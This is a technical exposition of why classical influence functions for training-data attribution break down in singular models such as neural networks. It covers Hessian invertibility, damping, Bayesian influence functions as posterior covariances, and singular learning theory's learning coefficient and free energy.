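# Why classical influence functions fail for singular models such as neural networks

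## What influence functions compute and what they assume

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less. Researchers who study neural networks use it to trace a prediction back to the training data. The examples with the largest influence on a prediction are the ones whose removal should change it most. Removing each example in turn and retraining would measure these changes directly, but this takes too much computation for a large network. An influence function instead estimates them from the one network already trained.

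The formula for the estimate inverts a matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. At a minimum, the inverse exists only if the loss curves upward in every direction around the trained parameters. Neural networks tend to break this condition because many different settings of their parameters compute the same function. Statisticians call such models singular. The evidence on how much this reduces the accuracy of the estimates ranges from theorems to retraining experiments.

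Influence functions are much older than deep learning. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, credit them to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, which deals with estimates that a few bad data points could spoil. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trace their use as a diagnostic to Cook's 1977 paper and the work that followed, which at first dealt with removing points from linear models. The problems were small, and one 1980 example that Koh and Liang cite had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method into deep learning and checked it by retraining models with a few thousand parameters. Six years later, Grosse and colleagues computed influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

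### From a question to a formula

A model has d parameters, collected in a vector w, and is trained on n examples. The loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how badly the model predicts example i, and the training loss L(w) is the sum of these losses over the training set. Training yields parameters ŵ. Influence functions estimate how the loss ℓⱼ on a query example j, which need not belong to the training set, would change if training example i had weight βᵢ instead of 1 in L.

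The reweighted training loss is

L_β(w) = β₁ℓ₁(w) + β₂ℓ₂(w) + … + βₙℓₙ(w),

and ŵ(β) is the parameter vector that minimises it. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Setting βᵢ to 0 deletes example i, and setting it to 2 adds a second copy. The influence of i on j is the derivative of ℓⱼ(ŵ(β)) with respect to βᵢ, taken where all the weights equal 1. A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, so using it to predict a deletion means extrapolating along a straight line from weight 1 to weight 0.

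The derivation uses the gradient ∇ℓᵢ(w), which is the vector of first derivatives of example i's loss with respect to each parameter. It also uses the Hessian H, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at ŵ. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The eigenvalue is positive if the loss curves upward in that direction and zero if the loss is flat to second order.

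Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, derive the formula with weights βᵢ and a summed loss, as here. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, go through the conditions one at a time. At a minimum the gradient of the training loss vanishes, so ŵ solves the equation

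β₁∇ℓ₁(w) + … + βₙ∇ℓₙ(w) = 0

when all the weights are 1. This is the first assumption: training has arrived at a stationary point.

The implicit function theorem gives two conditions under which this equation determines w as a function of the weights β near a known solution. First, the left-hand side must be continuously differentiable there, so the losses need two continuous derivatives. Second, the matrix of the left-hand side's derivatives with respect to w, which is H, must be invertible. If both conditions hold, then for weights close to 1 there is exactly one solution ŵ(β) near ŵ, and it changes smoothly with β.

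This step assumes that the minimum is isolated. If ŵ is a minimum and H is invertible, every eigenvalue is positive, so the loss rises in all directions and no other minimum lies close by. But an isolated minimum is not enough for the formula, which needs the inverse of H, because H can be singular even at an isolated minimum. For example, the function w⁴ has an isolated minimum at 0, but its second derivative there is zero. Adding a small term εw moves the minimiser to −(ε/4)^(1/3), which is about −0.03 for ε = 0.0001, and its rate of change at ε = 0 is infinite.

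With ŵ(β) in hand, substitute it into the equation and differentiate with respect to βᵢ at β = 1:

H · ∂ŵ/∂βᵢ + ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ) = 0, hence ∂ŵ/∂βᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(ŵ).

The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a change in the query loss:

IF(i, j) = −∇ℓⱼ(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ).

This is the classical influence function. A negative value means that giving example i more weight lowers the loss on j, so that i helps with j. The predicted effect of deleting i is the same number with the opposite sign. (Koh and Liang average the example losses instead of adding them, which makes their influence values n times larger and leaves the predicted effect of a deletion unchanged.)

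Written along the eigenvectors vₖ of H, with eigenvalues hₖ, the formula becomes a sum over directions:

IF(i, j) = −Σₖ (vₖ·∇ℓᵢ)(vₖ·∇ℓⱼ) / hₖ.

Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples. In a direction of small curvature, the parameters can move far without raising the loss on the rest of the data much, so an example that pushes them in that direction has a large influence. If a direction has no curvature, the formula divides by zero. The term becomes 0/0, which the formula leaves undefined, if the two gradients also have no component along that direction.

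Authors differ in how much they assume. Koh and Liang require a training loss that is strictly convex everywhere, and Grosse and colleagues describe the classical setting as one where the optimum exists and is unique. Barez and colleagues note that a local minimum is enough, so non-convexity alone does not invalidate the derivation. If the loss has many separate minima, the formula describes the one where the trained network sits. The more serious problem is that the derivation requires a stationary point and an invertible Hessian, and according to Barez and colleagues, neither condition usually holds in a trained network. Practitioners often stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting, and the Hessian at such a point can even have negative eigenvalues. Researchers have since reported inaccurate influence estimates in neural networks.

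### A case where every assumption holds

Suppose the data are n numbers y₁, …, yₙ from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The model has one parameter, θ. Up to a constant, minus the log probability of yᵢ is

ℓᵢ(θ) = ½(yᵢ − θ)².

Its gradient is −(yᵢ − θ) and its second derivative is 1. Adding up n second derivatives gives H = n, which is never zero. The training loss has a single minimum, at the sample mean, so θ takes that value in what follows. The formula gives

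IF(i, j) = −(yᵢ − θ)(yⱼ − θ)/n.

Extra weight on one point pulls the estimate towards points on the same side of the mean, which lowers their loss, and away from points on the opposite side, which raises theirs. A point exactly at the mean has no influence, because extra weight on it doesn't move the estimate.

Let n = 100, let the sample mean be 0, and take a training point yᵢ = 2 and a query yⱼ = 1. The influence is −2 × 1/100 = −0.02, so deleting yᵢ should raise the query loss by 0.0200. Without yᵢ, the other 99 points have mean −2/99, about −0.0202, and the query loss rises from 0.5000 to ½(1.0202)² = 0.5204. The true rise is therefore 0.0204, and the linear prediction is off by about two per cent. For a query at −1, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0200, which matches the exact fall to four decimal places. With 10,000 points instead of 100, the influence would be a hundred times smaller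 and the linear prediction even more accurate.

### The posterior and its Gaussian limit

The same example has a Bayesian interpretation, which connects the theory of singular models to influence functions. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over parameters and updates it on the data to get the posterior. When the loss on each example is minus its log probability, the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−L(w)), so parameters with a low training loss get high probability.

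For the Gaussian mean with a flat prior, the posterior is Gaussian, centred on the sample mean with variance 1/n, which equals H⁻¹. With 100 observations, the posterior standard deviation is 0.1. The inverse Hessian in the influence formula therefore measures how uncertain the parameter remains given the data. When the posterior is Gaussian and narrow, the whole formula is minus a covariance between two losses.

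How far does this extend beyond one toy case? The answer depends on a quantity called the Fisher information matrix. It is the expected value, over data that the model itself generates at w, of the gradient of the log probability multiplied by its own transpose:

I(w) = E[∇log p(x|w) ∇log p(x|w)ᵀ].

For any direction v, the number vᵀI(w)v is the average squared rate at which log probabilities change as the parameters move along v. It is zero only if moving along v changes no prediction to first order. For the Gaussian mean, I = 1.

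The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that in well-behaved models with enough data, the posterior is close to a Gaussian. Laplace had a version in 1810, and Doob gave the first formal proof in 1949, according to the history in *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024). *Weak convergence of Bayes estimators under general loss functions* (Requadt, Li and Munk, 2025) states the theorem under five conditions: the data come from the model at some true parameter θ₀ in the interior of the parameter space; the model's probabilities vary smoothly at θ₀, in a sense weaker than ordinary differentiability; the Fisher information at θ₀ is invertible; the prior density is continuous and positive around θ₀; and there are statistical tests that, as the data grow, distinguish θ₀ from all parameters more than any fixed distance away.

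Under these conditions, the posterior of √n(θ − θ₀) approaches a Gaussian with covariance I(θ₀)⁻¹ in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. On the original scale, the covariance is about (n·I)⁻¹. Since the Hessian H of a summed loss grows like n·I, the posterior covariance is approximately H⁻¹ for every model that meets the conditions, as it was exactly for the Gaussian mean. Replacing a posterior with this Gaussian at a minimum is called the Laplace approximation.

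Two of the conditions cause difficulties for singular models. The Fisher matrix must be invertible, and there must be tests that can distinguish θ₀ from distant parameters. Such tests cannot exist if some distant parameter gives exactly the same probabilities as θ₀, because no amount of data can distinguish identical distributions.

### Regular and singular models

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if it is identifiable, meaning that different parameters always give different probability distributions, and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. He lists neural networks, mixtures of Gaussians and hidden Markov models as singular, and gives the rule of thumb that a model with layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules is singular. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes neural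 networks "of virtually any architecture" as singular. Watanabe writes that a normal distribution approximates the posterior of a regular model for large samples, but the posterior of a singular model differs from any normal distribution.

Influence functions can work even when a model is not identifiable. A network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), computes the same function at (a, b) and (−a, −b). If a and b are both far from zero, these are separate points where the loss has positive curvature, and the classical formula works at either. The formula fails when equivalent parameters form a continuous set, which happens in neural networks in at least two ways.

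The first is rescaling. Many networks pass the input of each hidden unit through a ReLU, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c. So one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c, and divide its outgoing weights by c, without changing the network's function. For example, a unit with no bias, incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 2 can be replaced by one with weights 6 and 1. As c varies, the parameters trace out a curve along which every example's loss is constant. A minimum on this curve is therefore never isolated, and its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the curve. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 active units has at least 1,000 such directions. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, show more generally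 that for feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher matrix is degenerate at all nontrivial weight vectors, and the Hessian of the expected loss is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the true distribution. Many training procedures include a penalty on the size of the weights, which removes this particular flatness because the penalty changes along the curve. But the curvature it adds comes from the penalty, not from the data.

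The second way is for a unit to contribute nothing. If the best fit to the data requires a·tanh(bx) to be zero, then a = 0 works with any b, and b = 0 works with any a, so the minima form two lines that cross at the origin. On either line away from the origin, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and one zero eigenvalue. At the origin both are zero, because the loss nearby behaves like a²b², which has no quadratic part, and no Gaussian resembles exp(−a²b²). Watanabe points out more generally that no quadratic form approximates the expected loss near such sets. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes the same geometry in terms of the Fisher matrix, which loses rank along the set of parameters that fit exactly.

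Idle units are a less clear-cut failure case than rescaling. When the training data are noisy, a spare unit usually fits a little of the noise, so the Hessian of the training loss has very small eigenvalues where the Hessian of the expected loss has zeros. The formula then has a value, but dividing by a tiny eigenvalue hₖ can make a few nearly flat directions dominate it.

### Damping

The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a positive constant γ to every eigenvalue before inverting, which replaces H with H + γI. Koh and Liang used damping on a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps and whose Hessian was not positive definite. They set γ = 0.01 for the Hessian of the average loss, which is equivalent to γ = 0.01n for the loss summed over n training examples.

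Damping replaces each hₖ in the sum over directions with hₖ + γ. This barely changes the terms for directions with curvature far above γ. In the Gaussian example, γ = 1 changes the influence from −0.0200 to −0.0198. In a flat direction, the damped formula divides by γ instead of by zero, and if the gradients have no component along that direction, as with pure rescaling, the term is 0. Damping therefore handles exact symmetries well. But when the gradients do have components along a nearly flat direction, the result can depend almost entirely on γ. For example, if both components are 0.1 and the curvature is 0.001, that direction adds a term of size 10 without damping, about 0.1 with γ = 0.1, and about 0.01 with γ = 1.

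Kreer and colleagues point out that damping is equivalent to adding the penalty (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖² to the training loss. The penalty has zero gradient at ŵ, so if ŵ was a stationary point it remains one, and the penalty adds γI to the Hessian. The damped formula therefore gives the exact derivative of the query loss with respect to the weight on example i when training includes this penalty, which holds the parameters near ŵ. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty, and the classical derivation does not determine γ.

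## The classical formula as a Gaussian approximation to a posterior covariance

For the mean of a Gaussian sample, the inverse Hessian is the posterior variance of the parameter, and the classical influence is very nearly minus the posterior covariance of two losses. Such a covariance also exists in singular models, where the Hessian has no inverse. It measures how a posterior average changes when one example gains weight, whereas the classical formula measures how a minimiser changes. The two nearly agree in a regular model with plenty of data, and the steps that link them show which assumptions fail in a singular model.

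### Differentiating a posterior average

Give the examples weights βᵢ, as before, and let π(w) be the prior density. The reweighted posterior is proportional to exp(−L_β(w))π(w). Let φ(w) be any quantity that one can measure on the model, such as the loss on a query example. Its posterior average is

E_β[φ] = ∫ φ(w) exp(−L_β(w)) π(w) dw / ∫ exp(−L_β(w)) π(w) dw.

Kreer and colleagues define the Bayesian influence function (BIF) as the derivative of this average with respect to βᵢ, taken where all the weights equal 1. The weight βᵢ appears only in the exponent, where it multiplies ℓᵢ(w), so differentiating either integral brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ(w). The quotient rule then gives

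BIF(i, φ) = −E[φℓᵢ] + E[φ]E[ℓᵢ] = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ),

where the averages and the covariance are over the ordinary, unweighted posterior. If the parameters that fit example i well also tend to fit the query well, the two losses have a positive covariance and the BIF is negative. Extra weight on i then lowers the average query loss.

Moving the derivative inside the integrals requires justification. *Posterior covariance information criterion for general loss functions* (2022) uses the dominated convergence theorem, which requires a single integrable function that bounds the differentiated integrand for all weights near 1. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) assumes, among other things, that the average absolute log-likelihood of each data point is finite under the reweighted posteriors.

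These conditions can fail in a singular model if the prior is poorly chosen. For example, the training loss a²b² is minimized on both coordinate axes. With a flat prior, integrating exp(−a²b²) over a gives √π/|b|, and integrating that over b gives infinity, so the posterior does not exist. A Gaussian prior on a and b removes the problem.

The derivation makes no other assumption about the shape of the loss. The minimum need not be unique, the Hessian need not be invertible, and φ and ℓᵢ need not be differentiable in w. For example, when a small term εw is added to the loss w⁴, the derivative of the minimiser with respect to ε is infinite at ε = 0. Under a posterior proportional to exp(−w⁴), however, w has variance 0.338, so the derivative of the posterior mean at ε = 0 is −0.338.

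### Recovering the classical formula

To get from the covariance to the classical formula, Kreer and colleagues suppose that the model is regular and replace the posterior with its Laplace approximation, a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. Write Δ = w − ŵ for the displacement from the minimum. Both functions then have Taylor series around ŵ:

φ(w) = φ(ŵ) + g_φᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH_φΔ + …

ℓᵢ(w) = ℓᵢ(ŵ) + gᵢᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHᵢΔ + …

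Here g_φ and gᵢ are the gradients of φ and ℓᵢ at ŵ, and H_φ and Hᵢ are their Hessians. The covariance of φ and ℓᵢ is the sum of the covariances between every term of one series and every term of the other. Constants contribute nothing. Since Δ has covariance H⁻¹, the two linear terms contribute

Cov(g_φᵀΔ, gᵢᵀΔ) = g_φᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

With a minus sign in front, this is the classical influence function.

The covariance between a linear term and a quadratic term is zero. The Gaussian is symmetric around ŵ, so Δ and −Δ are equally likely. Flipping the sign of Δ flips the sign of the linear term but doesn't change the quadratic term, so the linear term and the product of the two terms both average to zero. The covariance between any odd-order term and any even-order term is zero for the same reason.

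The two quadratic terms require the average of a product of four components of Δ. For a Gaussian with mean zero, Isserlis' theorem expresses this average as a sum over the three ways of splitting the four components into pairs. One of the three cancels against the product of the two means, and the other two are equal. Together they give

Cov(½ΔᵀH_φΔ, ½ΔᵀHᵢΔ) = ½ tr(H_φH⁻¹HᵢH⁻¹),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The expansion therefore begins

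BIF(i, φ) ≈ −g_φᵀH⁻¹gᵢ − ½ tr(H_φH⁻¹HᵢH⁻¹) − …

In the Gaussian-mean example the posterior is exactly Gaussian and the losses are exactly quadratic, so the series stops here. The BIF is −(yᵢ − θ)(yⱼ − θ)/n − 1/(2n²), where θ is the sample mean. For 100 observations, a training point at 2 and a query at 1, this is −0.02005, compared with −0.02000 from the classical formula. The extra 0.00005 arises because adding weight to any point narrows the posterior, which lowers the average loss. Even a training point exactly at the mean, whose classical influence is zero, has this small effect.

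The classical term dominates because H is a sum over n examples, so it grows in proportion to n. Its inverse shrinks like 1/n, and a typical displacement therefore shrinks like 1/√n. Pairing a term of order k with a term of order m gives a contribution that shrinks like n^(−(k+m)/2). Pairing the two linear terms gives 1/n, and pairing the two quadratic terms gives 1/n².

The trace is only one of several corrections of order 1/n². Pairing a linear term with a cubic one gives another. The posterior's departure from a Gaussian also contributes at this order, because a real posterior is usually slightly skewed, and with skewness the pairings of odd and even terms no longer vanish. The Gaussian approximation gives the correct leading term but not the complete 1/n² correction.

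The argument for the leading term is also incomplete. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior and the Gaussian assign nearly equal probabilities to every event, but this alone does not control the average of an unbounded function such as a loss. The covariance also shrinks like 1/n, so an error that tends to zero could still be larger than the covariance. Work on the infinitesimal jackknife, described below, completes the argument for regular models.

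### Where the steps break in a singular model

Kreer and colleagues state that the assumption behind their expansion does not hold for deep networks. The covariance identity still holds, but the Laplace approximation needs H⁻¹, which does not exist when H has a zero eigenvalue. Damping H gives an invertible matrix, but the resulting Gaussian need not resemble the posterior, whose limit in a singular model is generally not Gaussian. The terms of the expansion are also no longer ordered by powers of 1/n.

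The least obvious of these failures is that the terms lose their ordering by size. Suppose that along one direction the summed loss grows like nw⁴ instead of ½nw². With 10,000 examples, the posterior standard deviation in that direction is about 0.06 instead of 0.01. For the quartic loss, the standard deviation shrinks like n^(−1/4), so the pairing of a term of order k with one of order m shrinks like n^(−(k+m)/4). The pairing of two quadratic terms therefore shrinks like 1/n, as slowly as the classical term does in an ordinary direction.

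The linear terms may also be missing in such a direction. If the Fisher information along it is zero at some point, the log probability there has zero slope along it for essentially every example the model can generate, so the damped formula assigns the direction no influence. But the individual losses can still curve along it, and their curvatures contribute a covariance of order 1/n. The damped formula omits this contribution, which is as large as those it keeps. With noisy data, the trained parameters usually lie slightly away from such a point, so the gradients along the direction are small instead of exactly zero.

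The accuracy of the damped formula depends on whether the individual losses vary in directions where the total loss is nearly flat. The losses do not change along exact symmetries, such as the rescaling of a ReLU unit, so these symmetries add nothing to the covariance. A zero eigenvalue alone therefore does not show that the damped formula is wrong.

### The Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife

The identity predates its use on neural networks. *The Loss Kernel* calls it a standard result from statistical physics, where the derivative of an average with respect to a force is a covariance. Statisticians who study the sensitivity of Bayesian analyses also found it. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, give a general version in which the changing quantity can be a parameter of the prior or likelihood, such as an example's weight.

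*The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2024) uses the identity to estimate how much a posterior mean would vary across datasets drawn from the same population. The usual method, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and recomputes the posterior each time. The infinitesimal jackknife needs only one set of posterior samples. It gives each data point a score equal to n times the posterior covariance between the quantity of interest and the point's log-likelihood. Because the log-likelihood is minus the loss, this score is n times the BIF. The estimate is the variance of the scores across data points, divided by n. On 56 regression models from a textbook, the initial sampling and the jackknife together took 58 minutes, while 200 bootstrap resamples per model took about 267 hours. The two methods gave similar results for regression parameters on the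 larger datasets but often differed on the smaller ones.

Giordano and Broderick prove that, as the data grow, the variance of the scores converges to the limiting variance of √n times the posterior mean. Their main conditions are these:

- The number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow.
- The prior is proper, positive and smooth.
- The log-likelihood has four continuous derivatives near the optimum, with a bound on the fourth.
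- The expected log-likelihood has a unique maximum, and parameters away from it fit the data worse with probability approaching one.
- The information matrix, which is the expected Hessian of one example's loss, is positive definite at that maximum.

The model need not be correct. The proof expands posterior averages in powers of 1/n and bounds the remainders for all the data points together, in mean square. These bounds control the averages, which convergence in total variation does not. They justify replacing the covariance scores with the classical formula when computing their variance, but only in regular models. A continuous set of equivalent best parameters violates both the uniqueness condition and the condition on the information matrix.

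They also study models in which the posteriors of some parameters do not narrow as the data grow. Suppose a researcher counts animals at many sites, each with its own unknown rate. The number of sites grows with the data, and each site's rate depends on only a few counts. The posterior of an overall parameter still narrows around one value, but the posteriors of the site rates do not, and no central limit theorem applies to them. In a simulation of this kind with one observation per site on average, the jackknife underestimated the true variance even when the dataset was large. With ten observations per site, its estimate was much closer but still somewhat biased.

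The second-order terms of the expansion cause this. In a regular model, the posterior average of a product of three centred quantities (the measured quantity and two log-likelihoods) shrinks like 1/n². If the site rates stay uncertain, it shrinks only like 1/n, and the sum of these terms no longer becomes negligible. Giordano and Broderick prove this for a class of models at one end of the path between the population and the sample. They conjecture that the jackknife is therefore inconsistent, but argue that the error is small when the uncertainty about the site rates is small.

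In these models the covariance is still the exact derivative of the posterior average, but extrapolating that derivative to a finite change in the data fails. The analysis covers statistical models with site effects, not networks, but the same risk exists in a neural network if its posterior stays wide in some directions. Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance removes the Gaussian assumption, but linear extrapolation may still poorly predict the effect of deleting an example.

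### The W-kernel

Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, collects the posterior covariances between the losses of all pairs of training examples into an n × n matrix, Wᵢⱼ = Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ). Each entry is the negative of the BIF of one training example on another. Iba calls n times this matrix the W-kernel. It measures similarity between data points, where two points are similar if their losses rise and fall together across the posterior.

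For a regular model with a fixed number of parameters and a weak prior, Iba shows that the W-kernel approaches a modified version of the Fisher kernel, an older similarity measure built from gradients. In this report's notation, Wᵢⱼ approaches ∇ℓᵢᵀH⁻¹∇ℓⱼ, which is minus the classical influence. This matches the leading term that Kreer and colleagues obtain.

The approximation also limits the rank of the matrix. Each classical influence depends on the examples only through their gradients, which have d components, so W should have about d eigenvalues that differ noticeably from zero, however many examples there are. Iba finds this pattern in small datasets. A two-parameter model of 59 lifespans from ancient Egypt gives two large eigenvalues, and a cubic curve with four coefficients and a known noise level gives four. When the noise level is also unknown, the model has five parameters, but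 W has five or six clearly nonzero eigenvalues and the cutoff is unclear. Iba suggests that the nonlinear role of the noise parameter may be responsible.

The diagonal of W contains the posterior variance of each example's loss. The sum of these variances is the correction term in Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, which estimates a model's loss on new data. In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, the nonzero eigenvalues of W approach 1, so the sum approaches d, the number of parameters. Watanabe's theory uses the same sum for singular models, where it need not approach d. The difference between the sum and d is one measure of how far a singular model's posterior covariances depart from those of a regular model.

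### Posterior averages and retrained networks

The BIF describes the average of a quantity over a distribution of parameters. Retraining a network without an example produces a single new set of parameters, which the training algorithm need not draw from the posterior. Kreer and colleagues place the BIF within distributional training data attribution, a framework that Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed in 2025. The framework accounts for the randomness of training by describing how the distribution of trained models changes when the data change. The BIF is the case where the distribution is a posterior and the change of interest is a shift in an average.

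In a regular model with plenty of data, the distinction between the minimiser and the posterior mean hardly matters, because the posterior is narrow and its mean lies close to the minimum. In a singular model, their responses to the same change in the loss can differ greatly. Adding 0.0001w to w⁴ moves the minimiser by about −0.03 and the posterior mean by about −0.00003. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A gap between the classical formula and the BIF therefore shows that the Gaussian approximation has failed, but not which of the two better predicts the effect of retraining.

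The classical formula also differs from the posterior covariance when the loss has separate minima. Suppose the posterior puts probability p on the region around one minimum and 1 − p on the region around another, and the losses barely vary within each region. The covariance of ℓᵢ and φ is then about p(1 − p) times the difference in ℓᵢ between the regions times the difference in φ. Extra weight on example i shifts probability towards the region that fits it better. The classical formula leaves out this shift because it follows only the minimum where training ended.

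Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian of precision γ centred at the trained parameters. The resulting local posterior gives little probability to distant minima when γ is large enough. The BIF computed from this posterior, called the local BIF, has the damped influence function as the leading term of its Gaussian expansion. It does not require training to have reached a stationary point, and it can be estimated from approximate samples of the local posterior. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses this estimator to track influence during training. Because γ determines which parameters enter the average, different values of γ define different local influences, even with perfect sampling.

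## What singular learning theory proves about the posterior

The covariance formula for influence holds for almost any posterior, but it doesn't specify the posterior's shape. For a regular model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior is approximately Gaussian in large samples, with covariance close to H⁻¹. Singular learning theory provides the corresponding result for singular models. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) derives their large-sample posterior using a theorem from algebraic geometry, the study of the sets on which polynomials and similar functions are zero. The main steps of the derivation can be understood without knowing that field, and they show how large influences are in a singular model and where the classical formula goes wrong.

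### Sets of minima that cross

Let K(w) be the expected loss on a fresh example at parameters w, minus the lowest expected loss any parameters reach. K is zero on the set of minima and positive everywhere else. If the model can represent the true distribution, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, a standard measure of how much they differ. On n examples, the training loss at w exceeds its value at the best parameters by nK(w) plus noise from the random choice of examples.

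A quadratic approximation can still work when the loss has infinitely many minima. Zwiernik (2010), in *An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models*, compares two sets of minima in the plane: the smooth curve xy = 1 and the crossing lines xy = 0. Near the smooth curve, we can choose one coordinate along the curve and another across it. The loss is constant along the curve and grows quadratically across it, so the Laplace approximation still works in the direction across. Near the crossing, where the loss behaves like x²y², no choice of coordinates separates the directions this way.

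### Coordinates that turn the loss into a product

A theorem that Hironaka proved in 1964, called resolution of singularities, deals with such points. It applies when K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents K near every point. Around the set of minima, one can then write the parameters as w = g(u) in new coordinates u, so that

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … · u_d^(2k_d),

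π(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) · … · u_d^(h_d)|.

The exponents kⱼ and hⱼ are non-negative integers, π is the prior density and b is a smooth positive function. The Jacobian determinant |g′(u)| accounts for how the change of coordinates stretches volume. One coordinate patch usually covers only part of the set of minima, but finitely many overlapping patches, each with its own exponents, cover all of it.

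The loss x²y² is already a product and needs no change. The substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss w₁² + w₂² of a regular model into the product u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so rescaling u₁ absorbs it. The loss then gives k₁ = 1, the Jacobian |u₁| gives h₁ = 1, and the exponents of u₂ are zero. A second patch, with the roles of w₁ and w₂ exchanged, covers the remaining directions. Geometers call this substitution a blow-up because it replaces the origin with the line u₁ = 0, where each point corresponds to one direction of approach to the origin. According to the version of the theorem that Zwiernik uses, a sequence of blow-ups is always enough to turn the loss into a product.

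### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

The exponents determine two numbers. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates with kⱼ > 0 in all patches. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch that share this smallest value. For w₁² + w₂², the only ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so λ = 1 = d/2 and m = 1, as for every regular model with two parameters. For x²y², both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For x²y⁴, the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

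These numbers say how quickly the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) ≤ ε. Watanabe's original derivation uses complex analysis, but Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, found a more elementary argument. Within one patch, suppose the coordinates are independent and lie between 0 and 1, with densities proportional to uⱼ^(hⱼ). Then −log K is a sum of independent terms −2kⱼ log uⱼ, and each term has an exponential distribution with rate (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). K is at most ε exactly when this sum is at least log(1/ε). The probability that a sum of exponential variables is very large depends mainly on the slowest rate, which is λ. If m terms share that rate, they contribute an extra power of a logarithm:

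V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

In a regular model, the near-optimal parameters fill an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2). With ten parameters, halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 32. If λ were 2 and m were 1, halving ε would divide the volume by only 4. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters, although it need not be a whole number. When K is a sum of squares in only some directions, λ is half the number of those directions, and the curvatures along them affect only the constant c.

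The Hessian does not determine λ. For example, K = w₁² + w₂⁴ and K = w₁² have the same Hessian at the origin, but λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 for the first and λ = 1/2 for the second.

### The free energy

Statisticians compare models by how probable each makes the data on average over its prior. Minus the logarithm of this probability is the free energy,

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−L(w)) π(w) dw.

Leave the noise aside and consider the integral of exp(−nK(w))π(w). The exponential is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is far above 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Watanabe proved that the noise adds only a random term that stays bounded as n grows. With w₀ any parameters in the set of minima, the result is

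Fₙ = L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded term.

The Laplace approximation gives

Fₙ = L(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + bounded term,

which agrees with the general formula only when λ = d/2 and m = 1. For a model with 1,000 parameters, 10,000 examples, λ = 50 and m = 1, the Laplace penalty is about 4,605 and the correct one about 461.

If several parts of the set of minima have different values of λ, the part with the smallest λ holds nearly all the posterior probability for large n. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) states that when parts tie for the smallest λ, the posterior concentrates on the one with the larger m. On the crossing lines of x²y², λ is 1/2 everywhere, but m is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere, so the posterior concentrates at the crossing, though only at a logarithmic rate. A region with slightly higher loss and smaller λ can also hold most of the probability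 at moderate n and lose it as n grows. Researchers have looked for this kind of phase transition during training.

An approximation can give an accurate free energy without matching the posterior closely. Bhattacharya and colleagues approximate a posterior in product form, such as one proportional to exp(−nx²y²), with a distribution whose coordinates are all independent. They prove that the best such approximation gives the correct λ, even though x and y depend strongly on each other in the true posterior. Influences are covariances under the posterior, so a correct λ is not enough to compute them.

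### The limiting posterior

The resolved coordinates also simplify the loss of each individual example. Write u^k for the product of the uⱼ^(kⱼ), so that K = u^(2k). Watanabe shows that the loss of example i, minus its loss at w₀, equals u^k · a(xᵢ, u), where a is an analytic function of u whose average over examples is u^k. Collect the deviations from this average in

ξₙ(u) = (1/√n) Σᵢ [u^k − a(xᵢ, u)].

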